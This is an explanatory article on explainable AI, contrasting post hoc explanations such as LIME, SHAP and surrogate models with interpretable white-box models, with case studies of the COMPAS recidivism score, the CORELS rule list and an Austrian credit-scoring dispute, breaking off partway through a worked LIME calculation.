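# Post hoc explanations of black-box models as approximations, and the case for white-box models

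## Black boxes, post hoc explanations and white-box models

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. The field exists because many machine-learning models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow the computations that produce their outputs. Some researchers leave the model as it is and, after training, use a separate procedure to produce a simpler account of it, called a post hoc explanation. Others build white-box models (also called inherently interpretable or glassbox models), whose actual computation their intended readers can follow. The two groups disagree about how much people can learn from a post hoc explanation and how often a white-box model can replace a black box.

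### What a model computes

A trained model is a function. It takes the features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, such as a probability of default or a decision to refuse. Training is the search for a function that fits past examples.

The simplest such functions are linear. They multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, so another £1,000 of debt shifts the score by the same amount for everybody. Most real relationships are more complicated. A model is non-linear if the effect of a feature changes with its own level, as when the second late payment matters a great deal but the tenth hardly matters. Features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of another, as when a debt of £14,000 counts heavily against someone earning £22,000 but not at all against someone earning £45,000. A random forest averages the outputs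 of many decision trees, and a neural network passes the features through successive layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions. Either can contain an enormous number of non-linear effects and interactions.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. A function can meet either definition without meeting the other. A company can keep a very short formula secret, and a neural network can remain incomprehensible even after a laboratory publishes every weight.

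### White-box models and their readers

Five families of white-box model matter most for the cases that follow.

- Rule lists put if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule whose conditions hold gives the output.
- Scoring systems award a few points for each of a handful of facts and turn the total into a risk.
- Additive models learn one curve per feature and add up the values read off the curves.
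- Case-based models compare a new case with stored examples and take the output from the ones it most resembles.
- Formal argumentation builds arguments for and against an output, records which attack or support which, and computes which to accept.

A linear model, rule list or decision tree is not necessarily easy to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can take in a linear model in which thousands of features contribute to the output, even if every weight is visible. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

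Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is transparent as a whole if a person could work through its entire calculation in reasonable time, in its parts if each input and parameter has a plain meaning, and in its training if the algorithm has known properties, such as always arriving at the same solution. A linear model with 5,000 well-named features is transparent in its parts but far from transparent as a whole.

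Interpretability also depends partly on the user's expertise and available time, according to *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018). Someone handling a disaster, for example, needs a simpler explanation than someone reviewing a loan. Rudin likewise treats interpretability as specific to a field, and as a matter of degree. Models at one end of the range let readers see how all the variables work together, while models near the other end have only a light constraint on their form, such as requiring the output to rise whenever a certain variable rises.

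So calling a model "white-box" is a claim about both the model and its readers, and it can be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives attention weights as an example. These are the numbers some language-processing networks use to weight different words of the input. Several researchers had treated them as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its output.

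### Explaining a model afterwards

A post hoc explanation can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all the inputs it is meant for.

- LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case.
- SHAP divides a single output among the features, using a formula from game theory.
- Partial dependence plots show how the model's average output changes as one feature varies.
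- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that bear most on the output.
- Counterfactual explanations give a changed input, usually a close one, for which the model would have decided differently.
- Global surrogates are readable models, such as decision trees, that an analyst fits to the black box's outputs over its whole range of use.

LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which are numbers giving each feature's share in an output. Like the global surrogate, LIME is also a surrogate model in the strict sense, meaning a simple model fitted to imitate a black box's outputs.

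Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a general definition of what such a model has to achieve. (Their own surrogates are small logic programs that imitate neural networks trained on people's tastes in recipes.) Call the black box f, the surrogate g, and the region of inputs in question A. Let L(g, f, A) measure how badly g imitates f on A, and let Ω(g) measure how complex g is, for instance by counting its rules or its non-zero weights. Then g is an explanation of f on A if

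L(g, f, A) ≤ L* + ε  and  Ω(g) ≤ κ,

where L* is the lowest error that any model of the chosen type can reach, ε is a small tolerance, and κ is the most complexity the reader can put up with. For a global explanation, A is the whole region where people will use the model. For a local one, it is a ball of some radius around a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, set up the same trade slightly differently: they minimise the sum L + Ω, with nearby points counting for more in L.

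The error condition requires only that g come close to the best that its type of model can do, and the best straight line through a highly non-linear function may still fit it poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that, with LIME, there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case in question. They propose estimating how well the explanation approximates the model and showing the user that estimate too.

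### Fidelity and faithfulness

That figure is usually called fidelity. Guidotti and colleagues describe it as an accuracy score that compares predictions with the black box's outputs instead of the true outcomes.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns under £30,000 and owes more than £10,000, and keeps this rule secret. An outside analyst sees ten applications with their outcomes and proposes the surrogate rule "refuse people who rent".

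| Applicant | Income (£) | Debt (£) | Home | Lender's model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 14,000 | rents | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | 25,000 | 12,000 | rents | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | 28,000 | 18,000 | rents | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | 24,000 | 11,000 | rents | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | 26,000 | 4,000 | owns | accept | accept |
| 6 | 29,000 | 6,000 | owns | accept | accept |
| 7 | 45,000 | 15,000 | owns | accept | accept |
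| 8 | 52,000 | 20,000 | owns | accept | accept |
| 9 | 60,000 | 3,000 | owns | accept | accept |
| 10 | 48,000 | 2,000 | rents | accept | refuse |

The two models agree on nine out of ten applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 90%. Fidelity is calculated without considering whether any of the applicants would have repaid the loan. It also depends on who is in the sample. Among the five renters alone, it is 80%.

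But the lender's model doesn't use housing. If applicant 1 followed the surrogate and bought a home, with income and debt unchanged, the lender would refuse the loan again. Paying the debt down to £9,000 would have secured the loan, but the surrogate doesn't show this. Removing applicant 10 from the table would raise fidelity to 100% without bringing the surrogate any closer to the lender's reasons. Rudin makes the same point about race and criminal record in models that predict reoffending.

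The surrogate lacks faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, not only what it outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge is relying on it. They also identify the assumption that would let someone infer faithfulness from fidelity, namely that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning process. The lender's table is a small counterexample to this assumption. Researchers use these terms loosely, though, and Ribeiro and colleagues write "locally faithful" where the quantity they measure is fidelity.

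For models that output a number, researchers often measure fidelity by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than always guessing the black box's average output. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tried to rebuild models' outputs by turning each explanation into one curve per feature and adding the curves. They then compared the total with the model's output on cases held back from the explanation. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. Adding separate curves ignores interactions between features, so these scores show how much a person could recover by reading the plots one at a time. The comparison is a little unfair to LIME, which shrinks its weights. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed the curves to be rescaled, LIME's score rose to about 0.76.

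Rudin argues that nobody should trust an explanation that is wrong 10% of the time, or the model behind it, in a high-stakes decision. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations lose information, but they think no method is likely to be perfectly faithful. They want measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or region of inputs.

Some post hoc explanations lose no information about the system they explain. *Argumentative XAI*, a survey by Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), divides post hoc explanations built from formal argumentation into approximate and complete ones. One of its complete examples concerns PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them. Researchers translated PageRank into an equivalent argument graph, in which pages and links are arguments that support or attack one another. Such exact translations exist mostly for systems that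 already have a clear formal structure, such as schedulers and logic programs. The survey's methods for neural networks are approximate.

### From expert systems to the present split

The first explanation facilities were built for programs that were not black boxes. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, used rules taken from human experts. One rule was, in effect, that if the organism is gram-negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the program's explanations in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If a doctor typed WHY in reply to one of the program's questions, MYCIN showed the rule it was using and the goal that rule served. If the doctor typed HOW, it showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or a reminder that the doctor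 had supplied the fact. MYCIN produced these explanations from a stored record of the rules it had actually applied, so they were faithful in a way that a surrogate is not.

According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), early expert systems failed to gain adoption because expert users did not understand the reasoning behind the recommendations. MYCIN could display a rule but had no representation of why the rule was correct, so a readable trace was not enough for its users to understand the system.

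Gunning and Aha recount in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that systems of this type also proved too brittle for the real world. The learned models that replaced them performed better but were opaque. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, drew up its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. It funded three strategies: changing neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, developing models with a more interpretable structure, and inferring an approximate explainable model from any black box by experimenting on it. LIME was the standard example of the third strategy.

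DARPA assumed in its programme that the best-performing models tend to be the least explainable, and illustrated this with a chart running from decision trees to deep learning. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek reports that the programme's user studies, with about 12,700 participants, found that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. However, the explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder users.

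Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism that post hoc methods approximate a system's outputs without explaining how it reasons. But he thinks her remedy is no longer available in many fields, because a large language model can't be replaced with a decision tree. He proposes a hybrid in which a language model handles the text and a Bayesian network, an explicit graph of variables and the probabilities connecting them, does the reasoning. The hybrid is still only a proposal, and Leonelli says that translating between the text and the network is an unsolved problem. Fossemò and colleagues stay with post hoc explanation, arguing that it doesn't affect the black box's performance, whereas transparent systems are often less accurate.

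One disputed claim is that post hoc explanations only approximate the models they describe. The PageRank translation shows that this is not true simply by definition, so anyone who makes the claim has to establish it for each method and say how much the error matters to a person relying on the explanation. Another disputed claim is that white-box models can replace black boxes. Whether they can depends on how accurate they are at a given task and whether the people who need to read them can understand them.

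## The COMPAS recidivism score and the argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin builds much of her case against post hoc explanation on COMPAS, a score that US courts, jails and parole boards use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, a US news organisation, fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin treats that model as an explanation that misdescribed the black box, and she proposes replacing COMPAS with a list of three rules.

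### A secret formula

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is made by Northpointe, now called equivant. Its scores come from a questionnaire of 137 items. Defendants answer some, and staff take the rest from criminal records. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the form does not ask about race, but it does ask whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. The software produces several scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

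Each score out of ten comes from a raw score. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the raw score for violent reoffending, which in ordinary notation is

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

The last three inputs are subscales, each of which combines the answers to a group of questions. The company does not publish the weights or how it calculates the subscales from the answers.

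COMPAS is a black box because the company that sells it keeps it secret. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand, without a machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company released it. An analyst studying a published neural network knows its inputs and can test it on invented cases. Outsiders studying COMPAS had only the scores of real defendants and some of the information used to calculate them.

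### ProPublica's model of the scores

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. For 6,172 of these defendants, the reporters fitted a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, to estimate the chance that COMPAS had rated a person medium or high risk. The features were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

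Race had a large weight. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no prior or later offences, the published weights give a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical Black man, they give 25.9%. ProPublica's headline figure, that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, comes from this comparison. But the relative gap depends on the defendants' other characteristics. With five prior offences each, the two men's chances are 45% and 57%, which makes the Black defendant about 26% more likely to get the higher score.

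This regression is a surrogate model in the sense of the previous section. ProPublica fitted it to the outputs of COMPAS, found that it needed race as a variable, and inferred that COMPAS scored Black defendants higher than comparable white ones.

ProPublica also compared the scores with whether defendants later reoffended. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants low risk, against 28% of Black defendants. These error rates don't depend on any assumption about the formula, so they hold even if the regression is wrong, though whether they show unfairness is a separate question.

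The company, equivant, rejected the finding of bias and said in its *Response to ProPublica* that the analysis contained errors, including misspecified regression models. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

### What the age curve revealed

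Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) raised a more specific objection in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, where they tested the company's formula against the Broward data. In that formula, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. Someone with no record, whose first arrest is the current one, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula is right, a plot of everyone's raw score against age should have a straight lower edge.

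The edge is curved. For the score covering all reoffending, the edge falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. A year of age seems to affect the COMPAS score much more for younger people.

This matters for the race finding because Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger. If a surrogate gets the effect of age wrong, some of the error can end up in its weight for race. Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, which isn't quite right, since ProPublica's published table sorts people into three age bands. But a weaker form of the objection still holds. On the estimated curve, the score drops by about 0.8 points between ages 25 and 45, and ProPublica's model puts everyone in that range in the same band.

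Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as a feature. Adding race lowered the typical error of a random forest only from 0.533 to 0.524, and the differences for three other types of surrogate model were similarly small. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

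That is good evidence against ProPublica's inference, but it doesn't rule out racial bias in COMPAS. The data contained none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use that are used to calculate the two scores, and answers to such questions could stand in for race. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the remainder, so much of the formula is still unexplained. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses could be verified only by the designers of COMPAS.

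Northpointe replied in 2020 that the formula in its guide was an informal description, and that a guide for practitioners was not the place to discuss how it transforms its variables. It also said that COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. Rudin, Wang and Coker took this as a sign that age does enter non-linearly, as they had conjectured, in their rejoinder *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). They added that the guide prints an equation, and that practitioners and reporters could easily make the same "error" of believing it.

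### Rudin's argument, premise by premise

Rudin argues from cases like this one that any explanation simpler than the black box it describes must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead, which would mean that the original model was interpretable all along.

This argument is persuasive for a global surrogate, which has to cover every input, but less so for an explanation of one decision. Rudin herself describes a lending model made of hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. A refused client needs to see only the ground that applied to her, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of late accounts. That explanation is short and exact without reproducing the whole model. The rules in Rudin's example are open to inspection, though, and finding an equally exact reason inside a neural network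 is much harder.

Her next premise is the objection to surrogates that are wrong 10% of the time. How serious this is depends on whether people can run the black box. Analysts who can run it can compare its output with the surrogate's for the case in front of them and discard the explanation when the two differ. A defendant with a COMPAS score can't do this. The check also catches only disagreements in output, and the more troubling errors occur when both models give the same output for different reasons.

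Rudin calls this the more important misconception. In all the recidivism datasets she has worked with, race is correlated with age and criminal history. A surrogate could therefore predict a model's outputs well with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are Black, even if the model never uses race. A judge or defendant who read that explanation would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

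An explanation can also be correct but leave out what matters. Rudin gives the example of two saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. A reader learns which pixels mattered but not why they count towards a dog. Researchers often print only the map for the correct label, so their readers can't see the problem.

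Her last point is that judges can't properly combine the score with information that isn't in the database. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to consider that separately. But a judge who doesn't know how much age or past offences contributed to the score can't tell how much weight to give the charge. In their 2020 rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues apply this argument to *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS partly because the score is only advisory. The judge in such a case understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Northpointe says that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues respond that "agency" does not include the person being scored.

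COMPAS illustrates well how a surrogate can fit a model's outputs and still mislead people about the reasons for them. It is weaker evidence about complex models that are open to inspection, because ProPublica's difficulties came largely from missing inputs and being unable to query the formula. Publishing the model would have solved the problem for COMPAS, unlike for a large neural network.

### How often a form contains an error

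Rudin also argues that complicated models invite clerical mistakes. Her example assumes that a COMPAS form has 130 items and that staff mistype 1% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

At a 1% error rate, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error, and about 37% would contain two or more. Rudin puts the first figure more cautiously, at more than one in two. Rudin and colleagues had earlier said that a 1% error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form, which is an exaggeration.

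The bigger problem is the number of items. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk assessment has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. Some of the six inputs are presumably whole subscales, so staff probably have to enter more than six items. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137 items. The table applies the same 1% rate to forms of different lengths.

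| What staff enter | Items | Forms with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS questionnaire, as in Rudin's example | 130 | 73% |
| Items behind the violence score | 26 | 23% |
| Public Safety Assessment, a fully published score | 9 | 9% |
| Age, sex and number of prior offences | 3 | 3% |

The argument still holds with the smaller number, but it is much weaker. Many errors would also change the final score little or not at all.

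Secrecy makes the errors hard to contest. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score, and noticed the mistake on his form only afterwards. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score. Transparent scores can also contain errors. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system, and the defendant killed a bystander after his release. But if the formula is public, anyone with the form can redo the calculation.

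### Three rules in place of COMPAS

Could a transparent model have done the job? Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) to answer questions like this. From the Broward data it produced the following list:

- If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
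- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The last line is a default and doesn't count as a rule. A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences fails the first condition but meets the second, so the list predicts arrest. At 24, with the same record, she would get the default prediction.

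CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ sets the penalty for each extra rule. With λ = 0.005, the value used for most of the Broward experiments, another rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. That means misclassifying about 31 fewer of the 6,217 people in each training set.

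The algorithm chooses from about 122 possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Because the order of the rules matters, these can form about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. CORELS avoids checking them all with a method called branch and bound. It builds each list from the top and records the best complete list found so far. The first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction, so adding rules to the end of a list can't correct mistakes made by earlier ones. Those mistakes, plus the penalty for the rules so far, set a minimum score for every list that starts the same way.

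Suppose the best list so far scores 0.350, and the first two rules of another list already get 34.5% of people wrong. With the penalty of 0.010, every list that starts with those two rules must score at least 0.355, so CORELS can discard them all without evaluating them. Angelino and colleagues add several other shortcuts. For instance, a rule that applies to less than a share λ of the cases can't be part of the best list, and when two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS only needs to extend the more accurate one. The search ends when CORELS has evaluated or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best list found is optimal. Rudin reports that this took under a minute for the Broward data.

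Northpointe objected that branch and bound is neither simple nor interpretable. Rudin and colleagues replied that a reader has to understand the model, not the algorithm that found it. This seems right. The proof of optimality shows only that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data with the same λ. Testing is needed to find out how well the list predicts for new people and whether some other type of model would do better.

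### How accurate the rule list is

Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 Broward records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. This half-point difference is negligible, because the results varied by almost two percentage points between test sets. Eight other learning algorithms, including random forests, did not differ significantly in accuracy either. Always predicting "no arrest" would have been right about 54% of the time, so none of these models is very accurate.

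CORELS was still about as accurate as COMPAS when Angelino and colleagues allowed it to use only age and prior offences. It predicted arrest for anyone with more than three priors and anyone under 25 with two or three. In 2018 Dressel and Farid got a similar result with a logistic regression on the same two features.

equivant responded to Dressel and Farid that they had probably developed and tested their scale on the same sample, which would make it look more accurate than it is. That criticism doesn't carry over to CORELS, whose test cases were separate and whose accuracy in training was at most about one point higher than in testing. The company's request for validation on an outside sample is more reasonable. All these records come from one county, and the rule lists had the advantage of learning from it. equivant also took the equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works well. Rudin's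 argument doesn't need COMPAS to predict badly, only to predict no better than something people can read.

To compare COMPAS with a yes-or-no rule list, Angelino and colleagues had to merge its ten levels into two, which discarded some information. ProPublica found that the ten-level score put 66.4% of pairs of defendants in the right order, compared with 63.6% for a version with only low, medium and high. For a judge who wants degrees of risk, a scoring system would be better than a rule list. Rudin gives one that predicts arrest within three years of release. It has five lines, each worth plus or minus one point, and converts the total into a risk between 11.9% and 95.3%.

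The rule list also has nearly the same racial pattern of errors as COMPAS, although it doesn't use race. Both wrongly predict arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones. With the rule list, the likely cause is visible. Black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 prior offences on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues don't claim that their lists are fair. They argue that visible rules let people debate whether prior offences should count for so much.

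### Two policy proposals

Rudin suggests that the law should forbid organisations to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. Companies could then be held to account for selling an opaque product that a transparent one could replace. To maintain the incentive to develop interpretable models, governments could pay a lump sum for a model and release it to the public.

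Her weaker proposal is that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They would then have to try those methods, and buyers could see how much accuracy, if any, they gained by giving up transparency. In Broward County, the report would have shown accuracies of 66.5% and 66.0% for the two kinds of model.

Applying the stronger rule would require defining "the same level of performance" and deciding which models count as interpretable, and Rudin leaves both open. She concedes that a ban applied too widely could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would be useful, but she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. The later section on a pneumonia risk model discusses how often white-box models can match black boxes on other tasks.

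COMPAS is still in use despite the criticism. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) evaluates its use in a New Mexico jail. Rudin and colleagues noted in 2020 that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, so its position on secrecy may have softened.

### In defence of approximation

Several philosophers accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them worthless. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that critics are asking for something nobody could use, because a completely accurate account of a complex model would be as opaque as the model. Any account people can understand therefore has to contain some falsehood. Scientists already learn from models that deliberately simplify the world, and Oh thinks post hoc explanations can work the same way if researchers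 state where the simplification stops being reliable and test what follows from it. Oh calls this condition "bounded factivity".

Rudin's answer to the dilemma is to avoid it by using a model that people can read. Oh's argument therefore matters most where no adequate white-box model is available.

Oh also argues that it is inconsistent to accept a white-box model's imperfect representation of the world but reject a post hoc explanation's imperfect representation of a black box. Oh overlooks a difference that matters to people affected by a decision. A defendant who asks why he got a high score is asking how the model produced it. The three-rule list may be wrong about whether he will reoffend, but it shows exactly how it reached its prediction. A surrogate for COMPAS could be wrong both about whether he will reoffend and about how COMPAS produced his score.

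Oh's defence covers open models that scientists use to study nature, and explicitly excludes proprietary systems. Its main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Attribution methods indicated that the best-performing network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the beta cells that make insulin. The explanations also led the researchers to suspect that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. They measured the distances and found a significant association after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. Oh admits that this is a single case, and that "bounded factivity" doesn't yet include a measure of how much simplification is too much.

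Medicine is a harder test, because doctors use the explanations to make decisions about individual patients. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match the mental processes behind their judgements either, and people rely on them anyway. They also cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system's output came with a saliency map. The maps made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Another experiment, by Wang and Yin, found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

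These benefits are real, and Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong somewhere doesn't rule them out. An incomplete explanation can still direct a radiologist to the right part of an X-ray. But Hatherley and colleagues also list studies in which explanations increased over-reliance on a system or made joint performance worse, so the benefit has to be established for each use. The lung study compared a black box plus explanations with a black box alone, so it didn't test whether an interpretable model would have been better than both.

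Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the question it is used to answer. Rudin and colleagues used one themselves when they studied COMPAS. Their age curve, a partial post hoc reconstruction from the outputs, was good enough to show that the published formula was misleading. But Glenn Rodríguez needed to know what his own score would have been with one answer corrected, which would have required the actual formula, or at least the ability to run it.

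Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model doesn't justify concluding that the phenomenon itself works the way the explanation describes. Researchers establish reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produces the outcomes, and two quite different mechanisms can lead to the same predictions.

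Oh and Jin think that idealisation can still justify a more modest claim, that an explanation can suggest how the phenomenon might work, provided that other theory or evidence makes the suggestion worth taking seriously. To find out how it does work, scientists need independent evidence, such as an experiment on the phenomenon itself. On this view, the attribution maps in the diabetes study supplied a hypothesis, but the reason to believe it came from the tissue measurements.

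White-box models have this limit too. Readers can see how the three-rule list reaches a prediction, but Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are predictive, not causal, and should not be used to make policy. The list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences and no arrest for a 22-year-old with one, but it doesn't follow that preventing the second offence would have prevented the later arrest.

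## A refused credit application explained by LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, rated her as not creditworthy enough. The customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted to know how the agency had arrived at that rating. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what people in the EU can ask to know about such decisions.

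As an explanation, the agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the score showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with refusing her credit for payments of €10 a month. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that the agency's information was factually wrong.

Austria's data protection authority had already ordered the agency to disclose more. The agency challenged the order, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing further. CK then challenged the city's refusal in the Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical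 formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data are treated as the same. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

With that material, CK or somebody helping her could have redone the calculation, which would help explain the refusal if the model were a simple formula. Redoing the calculation for a random forest or a neural network wouldn't make the refusal any clearer. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are meant for such models. The judgment doesn't specify what kind of model the agency used, so the calculations below use an invented lender.

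### Two models that refuse the same applicant

The lender looks only at whether an applicant has a credit card (x₁) and whether she has a car loan (x₂). Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender's model, f, approves people who have exactly one of the two. The rationale is that people with neither have no record of repaying anything, and people with both may owe too much. All four combinations are equally common. The applicant in this example has both, so f refuses her.

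A rival lender uses g = 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each debt lowers the output by 0.5. Both lenders approve anyone whose output is above 0.5.

| Credit card | Car loan | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 (refuse) | 0 (refuse) |
| yes | no | 1 (approve) | 0.5 (refuse) |
| no | yes | 1 (approve) | 0.5 (refuse) |
| no | no | 0 (refuse) | 1 (approve) |

Both lenders refuse this applicant, but they disagree about everybody else. To get credit from the first lender, she should clear one debt and keep the other, whereas the second requires her to clear both. A useful explanation should help her tell these situations apart.

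### LIME

LIME makes altered copies of the applicant by switching features on and off, and runs the black box on each copy. It then gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the applicant, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. With two features, that means finding the numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂ that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂)]²,

where the sum runs over the copies z. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²), where D(z) is the distance from the applicant and σ is a width that the user sets or leaves at the software's default. With only two features, LIME's limit on complexity makes no difference.

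If the width is very large, all four copies count equally. The model f approves half of the copies with a credit card and half of those without one, and the same is true for the car loan. Both slopes are therefore 0, and the linear model gives 0.5 to everyone. If the applicant took this explanation at face value, she would conclude that neither debt had anything to do with her refusal.

Now suppose the width is about 1.2, so that each changed feature halves a copy's weight. The applicant herself has weight 1, the two copies with one debt have 0.5 each, and the copy with no debts has 0.25, for a total of 2.25. The slopes follow from a few weighted averages:

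- The average of f is (0.5 + 0.5)/2.25 = 4/9.
- The average of each feature is 1.5/2.25 = 2/3, and its variance is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9.
- The covariance of each feature with f is 0.5/2.25 − (2/3 × 4/9) = −2/27.

The two features are uncorrelated under these weights, so each slope is the feature's covariance with f divided by its variance, which is −1/3. The intercept is 4/9 + 2 × (1/3 × 2/3) = 8/9. LIME's model is therefore 8/9 − x₁/3 − x₂/3. For someone with no debts it predicts 0.89, while f gives 0.

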